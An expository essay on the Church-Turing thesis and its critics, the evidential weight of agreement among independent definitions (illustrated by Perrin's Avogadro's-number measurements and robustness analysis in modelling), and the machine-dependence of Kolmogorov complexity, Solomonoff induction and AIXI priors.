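Turing replaced paper with tape, writing only that he thought everyone would agree that "the two-dimensional character of paper is no essential of computation." Gandy complained that Turing had argued this "much too briefly". When we add numbers on paper, the digits of each column stand directly above one another. If we copy the rows onto a tape end to end, those digits move apart, and for long enough numbers the distance between them exceeds any fixed *L*. For addition, we can solve this by writing the numbers column by column. In general, a machine can mark its place and travel back and forth between distant squares. This takes many more steps, but the number of steps doesn't affect what is computable.

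Dershowitz and Gurevich ask more broadly how we can be certain that a tape can represent "each and every elaborate data structure" someone might use in a calculation. Methods for copying squared paper onto a tape don't answer this question.

Rescorla (2007) finds a difficulty in how symbols represent numbers. Turing machines work on strings of marks, not numbers, so one has to choose a notation before one can say which function of numbers a machine computes. Suppose we write the number *n* as *n* strokes and add a dot at the end if the *n*th program eventually stops. By looking for the dot, a machine could then determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved to be impossible. We would naturally reject this notation because nobody could work out by rote how to write a number in it. But that reason relies on the idea of calculating by rote, which the analysis was meant to explain.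 Rescorla accepts Church's thesis, but concludes that the supposed conceptual analyses of calculability based on Turing's work are circular.

One could reply that Turing was analyzing the rote handling of symbols, and that his analysis does not depend on what the symbols stand for. It would then cover calculation with ordinary written numerals, which we already know how to use, and leave open what makes a notation a good one.

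In 1972 Gödel himself objected to Turing's assumption that the number of states of mind is finite. He wrote that Turing "disregards completely" that the mind "in its use, is not static, but constantly developing", and that the number of distinguishable states might "converge toward infinity" as it develops. If the number is finite, one can write a table of what the person does in each state for each possible combination of symbols in view, however remarkable any single state is. With infinitely many states, the table might never end.

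Turing had tried to do without states of mind altogether. He imagined a person who does only one step at a sitting, then leaves a note saying what to do next and how to write the following note. The notes and the symbols on the paper determine everything, so no one has to know what went on in the person's head. Gödel might have answered that a developing mind could write a kind of note that no earlier note called for, but that would take ingenuity, which an effective method must not require.

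So the criticism seems to be aimed at a claim about mathematical thinking in general, while Turing's analysis was about calculating by rote. Gödel drew this distinction himself in the note published in 1965, where he said that the existence of finite procedures that are not mechanical would have no bearing on whether the definition of a mechanical procedure is adequate. Turing may not have disagreed with Gödel about mathematical thinking in general. According to Sieg, in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, Turing admitted that mathematicians need non-mechanical steps of intuition to go beyond particular formal theories.

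How much of Gödel's objection still holds depends on what justifies the restrictions in Turing's analysis. Shagrir thinks that the limits of human senses and memory justify them quite convincingly. On that view, the restrictions are claims about human beings, and someone might show that one of them is false. Alternatively, they may follow from what it means to carry out fixed instructions without ingenuity. They are then less open to Gödel's objection, but the analysis depends more on how "effective" is defined.

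### Machines and axioms

Some machines can do more in a single step than Turing's analysis allows a person to do. In a cellular automaton such as Rule 110, all the cells update at once, so one step can change any number of symbols. In 1980 Gandy stated four axioms for what he called discrete deterministic mechanical devices, and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them, even one with a huge number of parts working in parallel. One axiom requires that what happens to each part depend only on its immediate surroundings.

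Gandy knew that his result didn't cover every conceivable machine. Newtonian physics allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, and he pointed out that some machines built with them could calculate things that no Turing machine can. He also set aside machines that are essentially analogue. Shagrir doubts that Gandy's axioms cover even all the machines that work by finite means. He considers three interpretations of what kind of machine Gandy had in mind and finds that none justifies the claim that Gandy had characterized finite machine computation.

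Church, Turing and Post were all trying to define what a person can calculate by rote. The agreement of their definitions may be evidence that they got this right, but it isn't evidence about whether some physical device could do more. Shagrir shows that recent textbooks nevertheless usually state the Church-Turing thesis as a claim about what computers can do, and some writers, including the artificial intelligence pioneer Allen Newell in 1980, cite the equivalence of the old definitions in support of that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this mistake the "equivalence fallacy".

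Several logicians have returned to Gödel's suggestion and looked for axioms for computation by people. In 1993 Joseph Shoenfield wrote that nobody had succeeded in proving Church's thesis from evident axioms "despite strenuous efforts", and around the turn of the millennium logicians still listed the problem as open. Sieg then turned Turing's limits into four axioms. He published them in 2008 and said they bore out Gödel's remarks.

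In *A Natural Axiomatization of Church's Thesis*, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2007) wanted axioms that did not depend on squares and tapes. Three of their postulates apply to step-by-step algorithms of any kind. An algorithm passes through a series of separate states, each state is a mathematical structure such as a list or a network, and each step examines and changes only a limited part of it. They doubted Turing's argument because it assumes that the data will fit on a tape. Their postulates avoid that assumption by allowing the data to have any structure.

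Their fourth postulate restricts what an algorithm has to start with. Without it, an algorithm could begin with a complete table of which programs stop and look up the answers. The version published in 2008 allows only "undeniably computable" operations at the start, which for functions of numbers means basic arithmetic. Dershowitz and Gurevich proved that every numerical function computed by an algorithm satisfying all four postulates is recursive. They still needed some informal judgment about what is calculable, as the word "undeniably" shows, but only about operations as simple as adding one.

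The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this theorem is not Church's thesis, because it doesn't mention effective calculability. The claim that the axioms describe effective calculability correctly is another thesis of the same sort, which somebody still has to accept. The same goes for Sieg's axioms. The objection seems right, but the new thesis is easier to argue about than the old one, because a critic can accept two axioms and dispute a third. Gödel in effect did this when he disputed the assumption that the number of states of mind is finite.

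Saul Kripke's 2013 argument is closer to Church's. He treats a calculation as a deduction from the instructions, and assumes that first-order logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every valid deduction in that logic has a formal proof, and Turing had already shown that a machine can find all such proofs, so a machine can do any calculation that a person can. This closes the gap in Church's argument, because the rules of first-order logic are known and a machine can follow them. A critic would now have to dispute the assumption that first-order logic is enough.

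Kleene thought that nobody could prove Church's thesis, because effective calculability is a vague idea. Mendelson disagreed, although he considered the equivalence argument inconclusive. He pointed out that the easy half of the thesis says that every recursive function is effectively calculable. This half involves the same vague idea, yet everyone accepts a simple proof of it. Turing never claimed to have proved the other half. He wrote in 1936 that all the arguments anyone could give were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and in 1954 he said of a closely related claim that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

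### What Gödel praised in 1946

Gödel's 1946 remark that Turing's concept does not depend on the formalism chosen seems to count against the view that Turing's analysis, rather than agreement between definitions, persuaded him. Chen reads the remark as crediting the success of Turing's analysis to confluence. The wording of the speech gives that reading some support. Gödel was talking about "general recursiveness (or Turing's computability)", so his praise applied to his own 1934 definition as much as to Turing's, and he did not mention the analysis of a person calculating.

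But Gödel was explaining why the concept is important, and by then he had long been satisfied that it was correct. He also contrasted computability with provability and definability, which he said one could define only relative to a given language. By his incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. A stronger system can prove that statement but leaves others unproved. By contrast, Gödel had observed in an abstract published in 1936 that all the computable functions are already available in a single system, and that moving to systems of higher order adds none.

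One logician could discover this kind of stability alone, by strengthening a single system and finding that the class of computable functions doesn't grow. It resembles Kleene's failure to escape from the λ-definable functions by diagonalization more than it resembles the agreement between Church's and Turing's independent definitions. It may still have made Gödel more willing to accept the thesis, since he published the observation in the same year as Turing's paper. But when he later explained what had made the definition adequate, he credited Turing's analysis of mechanical procedure.

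## Avogadro's number and the evidential weight of independent agreement

Agreement between definitions did not persuade Gödel, but many scientists who still doubted in 1900 that atoms exist changed their minds when different measurements agreed. Chemistry had given them only relative weights. An oxygen molecule weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen molecule, and this ratio would be the same if both were a thousand times lighter. Chemists could therefore use atoms in their calculations without believing that atoms exist.

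To find the weight of a molecule, one needs Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen, or in any gas that fills the same volume at the same temperature and pressure. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Nineteenth-century physicists estimated N from the viscosity of gases, treating gas molecules as colliding balls, and got values between 4 × 10²³ and 12 × 10²³. The French physicist Jean Perrin admired this work but did not find it conclusive, because it relied on simplifications such as spherical molecules and on the molecular hypothesis itself, which was in dispute. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter* (1926), Perrin said that conviction would come if "entirely different paths" led to the same values.

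### Weighing a molecule with a microscope

Tiny grains suspended in water never come to rest. The botanist Robert Brown observed their irregular jiggling in 1827. If molecules exist, their collisions with the grains explain this Brownian motion, and the grains should behave like very heavy molecules. Air gets thinner with height, so a suspension of grains should too, but over a much shorter distance.

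Perrin tested this with gamboge, a yellow resin. Grains of equal size were hard to get, and he once spent months centrifuging a kilogram of resin to obtain a few tenths of a gram of them. *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (Perrin, 1910) describes the experiment he considered his most accurate. He counted 13,000 grains at four levels, each 0.03 millimetres above the last. The counts were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12, so the number of grains roughly halved at each step.

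The density of oxygen halves with every 5 kilometres or so of height, about 170 million times the distance for the grains in water. Each grain's weight, minus its buoyancy in water, therefore had to be about 170 million times the weight of an oxygen molecule. Perrin knew the size and density of the grains, so he could calculate their weight and, from it, the weight of a molecule. After accounting for temperature, he obtained N = 7.05 × 10²³.

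Einstein's theory of Brownian motion offered a second way. If *x* is the distance a grain wanders along a line in time *t*, the average of *x*² should be

*RTt* / (3πη*a*N)

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the temperature, η the viscosity of the liquid and *a* the radius of the grain. One can measure everything here except N. Other physicists had meanwhile obtained N from phenomena that have nothing to do with resin. These are the values Perrin had in 1909 and those in his lecture of 1926, in units of 10²³:

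| Phenomenon | How it gives N | 1909 | 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grains thinning out with height | Ratio of a grain's weight to a molecule's | 7.05 | 6.8 |
| Grains wandering | Einstein's formula | 7.15 | 6.4 |
| Grains rotating | A similar formula for angles | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Blue of the sky | Amount of sunlight that air molecules scatter | 3 to 15 | 6.5 |
| Charged droplets and dust | Size of the smallest electric charge | 6 to 9 | 6.1 |
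| Radioactivity | Counts of single particles from radium | 6.2 to 7.1 | 6.2 to 7.0 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | Energy at each wavelength | 6 to 8 | 6.4 |

Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist who had long argued that science could do without atoms, had changed his mind by 1909, citing the work on Brownian motion among his reasons. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1912 that Perrin's result was all the more convincing because entirely different procedures had led to it. Without molecules, Avogadro's number N would be just a constant in several unrelated formulas, and there would be no reason for it to have the same value in a law about resin as in a law about radium. Perrin pointed out that equating two of the formulas directly connects, for example, Brownian motion with radioactive decay. Someone who rejected molecules would have to accept that connection without an explanation.

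Mayo (1986) separates two conclusions that people often confuse. The first is that the values of Avogadro's number do not agree by chance. The second is that molecules are the reason they agree. To draw the second conclusion, we need both the agreement and laws, such as Einstein's, that describe how molecules would produce each effect.

The 1909 values also show that close agreement can make results look more accurate than they are. Four of them lay between 7.05 and 7.15, and all four were 17 to 19 per cent too high. The two that came from radium relied on the same count of the particles it emits. Perrin's colleague René Costantin later found that grains move more slowly near a wall, which was one source of error in the work on wandering grains. Perrin's most careful measurements, made close to the bottom of the vessel, had given 6.9, while measurements away from the walls gave 6.4. None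 of this reopened the question of whether molecules exist, because without molecules the values could have differed by a factor of a thousand.

### Consilience and robustness

In 1840 the English philosopher of science William Whewell gave the name "consilience of inductions" to cases in which a theory drawn from one class of facts also explains a different class. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, explains both the orbits of the planets and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Chen notes that scientists often use "consilience" for what logicians call confluence. Whewell believed that no theory with this kind of support had ever turned out to be false. But another of his examples was the wave theory of light, which then included the assumption that light waves travel through an ether filling all of space. Physicists later rejected that assumption, though they still describe light as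 a wave.

In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins proposed a similar test for mathematical models. Every model of an ecosystem contains simplifications that the modeller knows to be false, so a result may come from the simplifications rather than the biology. Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

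Their usual example is about predators and prey. In the simplest model, with *V* prey and *P* predators,

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *r* is the rate at which prey multiply without predators, *m* is the predators' death rate, *a* is how efficiently predators catch prey, and *b* is how many new predators each catch supports. The average populations of prey, *V* = *m*/(*ab*), and predators, *P* = *r*/*a*, are those at which both rates of change are zero. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*. If each changes by a fifth, the average number of predators falls by a fifth and that of prey rises by a fifth, so spraying can leave a farmer with more pests. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, shows that the pesticide still favours the prey over the predators if one adds a limit on the prey population or on how much a predator can eat. In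 the simple model, the populations also rise and fall forever in regular cycles, but adding any limit on the prey population removes this result.

In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt gave a simple reason why agreement should be strong evidence. If each of *n* methods has a chance *p* of misleading us, and their failures are independent, then the chance that all of them mislead us is *p*ⁿ. Three such methods that each fail one time in ten will fail together only one time in a thousand.

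Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, denied that Levins's models could be independent, since he required them to share an assumption. The models may therefore agree because they share a false assumption. Agreement guarantees that a result is true only if we already know that at least one of the models is true, and modellers rarely know this. Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that he was trying to find out what follows from the shared assumption. If it leads to the result whichever admissible simplification is added, then the shared assumption is enough and the simplifications don't matter. We have to find out by observation whether that assumption is true.

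Weisberg's defence is similar. In his view, robustness analysis finds a conditional: if predators and prey depend on each other in this way, then, other things being equal, a pesticide will help the prey. Our confidence that the conditional holds for real animals comes from earlier successes in describing populations with equations of this kind. This seems a sensible defence of the biologists, but it gives little support to the idea that agreement alone can show the shared assumption to be true.

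Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni (2010) considered models that share an assumption but differ in the assumptions made for mathematical convenience. They argued that if we have no reason to expect one of these convenient assumptions to cause the same error as another, agreement between the models should make us more confident that the shared assumption produces the result. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, objects that the results are not independent in the way this argument requires, because learning that one model with the shared assumption gives the result gives us more reason to expect it from the next. Harris contrasts models with bathroom scales. When several scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the person's weight causes the readings, but real predators don't cause anything in a model's equations. Dethier, in *The Unity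 of Robustness*, disagrees and holds that the value of agreement depends on the same factors for models as for experiments.

Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that independence is the wrong requirement even for experiments. Brown's tests with pollen and with inorganic dust were nearly identical apart from the material, so a fault in one was likely to be a fault in the other. Schupbach prefers an account on which varied evidence is valuable because it eliminates rival explanations. The dust moved too, which ruled out the explanation that the pollen moved because it was alive. The French physicist Louis Georges Gouy later found that the motion was the same at night in the countryside as by day near a busy street, which ruled out vibrations from traffic. He also cut the light a thousandfold, and the grains moved as before.

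This account applies well to definitions. The lambda calculus and Gödel's equations both treat calculation as derivation, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in that idea. Turing started from a person calculating on paper, and he might well have arrived at a larger class of functions if derivation had been too narrow an idea of calculation.

### The odds when errors are shared

The following model is an invented illustration, not a result from the literature. Suppose that several definitions agree, and compare two possibilities: either they are all right, or they miss the concept. If they are right, agreement is certain. If they miss, let *s* be the chance that a shared assumption makes them all miss in the same way. Otherwise each further definition matches the first by accident with chance *q*. The chance that *n* definitions agree although they miss the concept is then *s* +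 (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ⁻¹, so their agreement multiplies the odds that they are right by

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ⁻¹)

With *q* = 0.1, this gives:

| Chance of a shared error, *s* | Two definitions | Three | Four | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 34 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |

When *s* is 0, the multiplier grows without limit, as in Wimsatt's calculation. Even a modest chance of a shared error makes it level off. With *s* = 0.2, the third definition adds a little and the fourth almost nothing. A sceptic who starts with odds of nine to one against the definitions can never get past a probability of 36 per cent, however many are added. To raise that limit, one has to reduce *s*, by finding a definition that doesn't share the suspect assumption or by arguing for one of the definitions directly.

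Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann studied a more detailed model in 2003, in which measuring instruments may be unreliable. They found that varied evidence is not always stronger. In a simplified version, each instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive reports from different instruments multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by about 5, but two from the same instrument multiply them by about 7. This is because an instrument that reports at random would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repetition is also evidence that the instrument works. If the chance of reliability is 60 per cent, different instruments give stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by about 72, compared with about 39 for the same instrument.

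As Harris points out, Bovens and Hartmann assume that unreliable instruments report at random. But an instrument that accurately measures the wrong thing would also give consistent reports. In the simpler model, their assumption amounts to setting *s* to 0. For definitions, *s* is the main worry, because logicians who misunderstand calculation are unlikely to do so at random, especially if they attended the same lectures.

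### Results that drop out of the list

Perrin's table leaves out some measurements of Brownian motion. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed grains of rubber latex and found that they moved almost three times as far as Einstein's formula predicts. In slightly acidic water they moved only about a ninth as far as in neutral water, although the formula predicts no such difference. French physicists concluded that something was wrong with Einstein's theory. Perrin then had a student repeat the measurement with grains of known size, and the results fitted the formula. He decided that some unknown complication or systematic error had spoiled Henri's measurements.

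Perrin had reasons besides the disagreement for leaving out Henri's result. Henri had only estimated the size of his grains, and when Perrin tried acid himself, it made no difference away from the walls. But a reader who sees only the final table can't tell whether someone left out a result because it was faulty or because it didn't fit.

The effect on the odds can be large. Suppose *s* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1 as before, but people try ten alternative definitions and publish only one that matches the first. The chance that at least one of the ten matches by accident is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so the agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.4 instead of 3.6. If people instead try one alternative, but there is an even chance that they will adjust a mismatched definition until it agrees, the multiplier falls to about 1.6.

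So we need to know why people gave up or changed the candidates that disagreed. Ackermann's function was reason enough to reject the primitive recursive functions, regardless of which functions rival definitions included. Bernstein and Vazirani's repair of the quantum Turing machine is harder to assess, because they made it with Turing's definition in mind.

The order in which people work matters too. Perrin stressed that he had published before a physicist named Moulin calculated N from the helium that radium produces. Moulin therefore didn't influence Perrin, but he knew what number to expect. Church's offer to Gödel was a better test, because it came before Gödel had proposed a definition.

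### From a quantity to a concept

Agreement between definitions is in some ways better evidence than agreement between measurements. Someone has to judge whether 6.4 and 6.8 are close enough to count as the same number, but two definitions either cover the same functions or they don't, and a single function that only one of them covers shows that they can't both be right. Harris asks people who rely on agreeing models to explain why the truth of a result should make the models agree. This is easy to explain for definitions if the concept is definite enough, because two definitions that both capture it exactly must pick out the same things.

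But definitions are much more likely than measurements of N to agree by accident. N could have been any of a vast range of numbers, so unrelated methods were very unlikely to come within 20 per cent of one another by luck. Mathematicians choose from a far smaller range, because they prefer classes of functions that stay the same when one combines their members or adds plausible new rules, and few classes do. Péter's variations all led back to one such class, which was still too narrow. For definitions, *q* may therefore be much higher than 0.1. If it is 0.5, and *s* is still 0.2, two agreeing definitions multiply the odds by only 1.7.

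The agreement is also a theorem, so it could not have turned out otherwise. Proving it can still be evidence. Church did not know in 1933 which definitions he and Kleene would be able to prove equivalent, so he could reasonably become more confident once they had done it. Standard probability theory leaves no room for this, because it describes someone who already knows every consequence of what they believe. In that theory a provable statement has probability 1 from the start, and learning it should not change our confidence in anything else. Repetition is less useful here than it was for Perrin, who learned something each time he changed the resin, the liquid or the temperature, because a second proof of the same equivalence mainly protects against a mistake in the first.

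Molecules push grains around whether or not anyone has thought of molecules, but a concept can affect a definition only through the people who understand it. Church's and Turing's definitions may agree because both men knew from experience what it is to calculate by rote, or because both knew modern logic. The equivalence theorem doesn't help us choose between these explanations, so Kreisel's worry about a systematic error applies. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes the argument from equivalence as evidence for a falsifiable scientific hypothesis, and calls Turing's and Kripke's arguments "vastly superior".

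Perrin thought that seeing molecules directly would bring "a certitude of a different order" from the agreement among his numbers, and physicists have since made images of single atoms. Nobody can see a concept directly, so the closest substitutes are to analyze what it involves, as Turing did, or to try a definition on one example after another, as Kleene did with the lambda calculus.

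## Algorithmic complexity and its dependence on the chosen machine

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each proposed measuring the complexity of a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Their definitions agree only up to an additive constant, whereas Church's and Turing's definitions of computability agree exactly.

Write programs as strings of 0s and 1s, and choose a universal machine U. The algorithmic complexity of a string *x* on that machine, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is

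*K*ᵤ(*x*) = the length of the shortest program *p* for which U(*p*) = *x*

A string of a million zeros is simple in this sense because the Python program print("0"*1000000), which is 18 characters or 144 bits long, prints it. A million coin tosses usually have no program much shorter than the list of results. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 999,990 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand of the million-bit strings can have such a program.

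No machine can compute *K* for every string. One can keep finding shorter programs for a string, but Gács (2021) explains in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that one cannot know how long to keep looking.

### Prediction, information and program size

At the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy suggested that every mathematical problem comes down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff, who wanted to predict, replied that predicting how a sequence will continue didn't seem to fit. McCarthy asked whether we would accept a machine's next output as a reasonable continuation if we had seen it print the beginning of the sequence. The conversation went no further, according to Gács and Vitányi (2011) in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*.

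Solomonoff published his answer in a November 1960 report. He gave each sequence a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of digits in its shortest binary description. In the modern version of his theory, *M*(*x*) is the probability that the output of a universal machine fed with coin tosses begins with *x*. The probability that *y* comes next is then *M*(*xy*)/*M*(*x*). If every other digit of a sequence comes from π and the rest are random, this formula eventually predicts the digits of π almost with certainty and gives each possible value of a random digit a probability of one in ten. Program length was a by-product for Solomonoff. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he offered four models of prediction and thought the first was probably equivalent to the other three.

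Kolmogorov came to algorithmic complexity from information theory and the study of randomness. In 1948, Claude Shannon had measured information using the probabilities of the messages a source might send. Kolmogorov wanted a measure for a single object, without reference to a source. Chaitin studied the size of programs for printing binary sequences, and Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes that Chaitin was motivated by randomness.

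Solomonoff's report went to every US Air Force contractor with even a vague interest in the subject, and Marvin Minsky described its findings in 1961. The report doesn't seem to have reached Moscow. Gács and Vitányi date Kolmogorov's first lectures on the subject to about 1961, but Kolmogorov wrote that he reached his conclusions in 1963 and 1964, before he knew of Solomonoff's work. He published them in 1965. From 1968 Kolmogorov referred to Solomonoff, who had received little attention until then, and said he had made the basic discovery "independently from and simultaneously with" him. Chaitin published his first paper on program size in 1966. According to Gács and Vitányi, he properly defined the complexity at the end of a second paper. He submitted that paper in 1966, revised it in 1968 and published it in 1969, and the published version cites both Solomonoff and Kolmogorov.

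Solomonoff and Kolmogorov worked independently, in different countries and on different problems, and Chaitin probably also began independently. But all three defined a description as a program for a universal machine, an idea they got from Turing.

### Translating from one machine to another

The basic discovery that Kolmogorov had in mind is the invariance theorem. Suppose that U and V are both universal machines. Some fixed string *t* makes U behave like V, so that U(*tp*) = V(*p*) for every program *p*. If *p* is the shortest program for *x* on V, then *tp* is a program for *x* on U, and therefore

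*K*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *K*ᵥ(*x*) + length of *t*

A program that translates in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged. The two complexities of *x* therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator, which does not depend on *x*.

The proof needs slightly more from a machine than the ability to simulate every other machine. A machine that requires every bit of a program to appear twice, so that 01 becomes 0011, can do anything U can, but all its programs are twice as long, and no constant bounds the difference. The theorem covers only machines that can run any other machine's programs unaltered after a fixed prefix. Gács and Vitányi call these machines optimal. Excluding the doubling machine is reasonable even apart from the theorem, because it wastes half of every program.

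The invariance theorem is very useful for long strings. As pieces of an infinite sequence get longer, the difference in complexity per digit between any two optimal machines approaches zero. The theorem establishes much less about a single finite string than it appears to.

Müller gives a simple example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If *s* is the result of a million coin tosses, we can build a machine that prints *s* when its program is 0, and when the program begins with 1 passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. This machine is also universal, and on it *s* has a complexity of 1. Every other string is one bit more complex than on the ordinary machine, so if a million zeros took 144 bits, they now take 145 and are more complex than the coin tosses. The invariance theorem still holds, but the translator that lets the ordinary machine simulate the new one has to contain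 *s*, which makes it about a million bits long.

The same trick works for any string. One can also make a string more complex by building a machine that ignores every program that doesn't begin with a thousand zeros. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, conclude that one can set the complexity of a particular string at will by choosing a suitable language. Most people would call a machine with *s* built into it unnatural, but it is difficult to define "natural" without relying on a machine one has already chosen.

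### Looking for a natural machine

To look for an answer by experiment, Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, and counted how often each three-digit string appeared in the output. Among the Turing machines, 000 and 111 were the most common, followed by 010 and 101, and then the other four strings. The cellular automata gave the same order, once strings that are reversals or negatives of one another were grouped together. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because three groups can come in only six orders, so there was a one-in-six chance of a match by luck.

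Müller tried to define naturalness mathematically, on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The machine with *s* built in can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, whereas the ordinary machine needs a million bits to imitate it. His method feeds random bits to any universal machine. After each bit, the machine behaves like some other machine, depending on what it has read, and the method follows only the bits that lead to universal machines. If this random walk settled down and spent a definite share of its time at each machine, the shares would measure how natural the machines are. Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give every string a probability, and hence a complexity, that did not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

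The walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructed an infinite sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …. The machine Mᵢ reads *i* bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of moving along the sequence is 1/2 at the first step, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of never coming back.

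Müller found smaller collections of machines on which the walk does settle. In one, a short bit string resets every machine to a universal machine chosen in advance. But this guarantees the chosen machine a sizeable share of the probability, so the result still depends on an arbitrary choice.

He also gave a more general reason for the failure. Suppose we change every machine's output by a fixed rule, such as swapping only *s* and the string of a million zeros. This doesn't change which machines can imitate which, so a measure based only on imitation must assign *s* and the million zeros the same probability. The same argument applies to any two strings, so all strings must have the same probability, which is impossible for infinitely many strings unless that probability is zero.

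Müller compares such a swap to renaming the objects that the strings describe. To measure the complexity of a gas, for example, one has to write down the positions and speeds of its particles in some format, and another format would give other strings. He concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. That goes somewhat beyond what he proved, since one could reject the swap as unnatural because its rule contains *s*. But that requires a separate standard of naturalness, which the walk was supposed to provide.

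### When the constant matters

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter wrote that, thanks to Solomonoff, one can argue that the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved. For prediction, this claim is defensible even though complexity depends on the chosen machine. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most roughly the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine may add many mistakes, even a million, but the number is limited, so the mistakes eventually stop.

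Rathmanner and Hutter also suggested that optimal intelligence may be just optimal inference combined with optimal decisions. Hutter had already designed an idealized agent, AIXI, along these lines. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

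"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow any computable rule of behaviour, however silly. The construction uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives it no further reward once it breaks the rule. One can choose a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that AIXI initially gives it a weight of, for example, 99 per cent. If total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, AIXI expects at most about 0.01 from breaking the rule, because doing so earns reward only in the other environments. AIXI therefore follows the rule as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Meanwhile, its observations are the same as they would be in a normal environment, so if the threat is empty, it never finds out.

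A predictor can recover from a bad machine because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, but AIXI may not, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter mention that making the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend can reduce the problem.

They also constructed a machine for an agent with a fixed lifetime, which scrambles the agent's actions so that all ways of behaving look equally good. They called this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's life. They noted that Solomonoff's predictor has a similar weakness, because its bound on mistakes guarantees nothing if the shortest program is longer than the number of predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior, which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

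These results also affect a proposed definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it is designed and tested with the same machine. With different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable way of behaving can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure "entirely subjective".

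### Shortest programs and random programs

Even on a fixed machine, complexity can be defined in more than one way. In plain complexity, Kolmogorov's original version, the machine is given a program and the position where it ends. In prefix complexity, no program may be the beginning of another, as with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, so the machine can detect the end of a program from its bits alone.

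A program that contains an *n*-bit string and prints it needs about *n* bits under the plain definition. Under the prefix definition, the program must also encode its own length, and Gács gives a bound of *n* + 2 log₂ *n* plus a constant. For a million-bit string, the 2 log₂ *n* term is about 40 bits.

No constant bounds this difference for all strings. If a prefix machine reads coin tosses as its input, the chance that they begin with a particular program of *n* bits is 2⁻ⁿ. The tosses can't begin with two different programs, so these chances add up to at most 1. If *n* + *c* bits were enough for every string of *n* bits, the programs for the 2ⁿ strings of each length would add at least 2⁻ᶜ to the total, and since there are infinitely many lengths, the total would be infinite.

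The prefix version is worth the extra bits because it connects complexity with probability. Solomonoff's first attempts had run into the problem that his probabilities added up to infinity, and he dealt with it by an ad hoc correction. With a prefix machine the problem disappears. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that coin tosses make the machine print *x* and stop. The coding theorem, in the form given in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), is that for some positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, which depend only on the machine,

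*c*₁2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾ ≤ *m*(*x*) ≤ *c*₂2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾

Equivalently, −log *m*(*x*) equals *K*(*x*) up to an additive constant. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* credits the theorem to Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, and to independent work by Chaitin.

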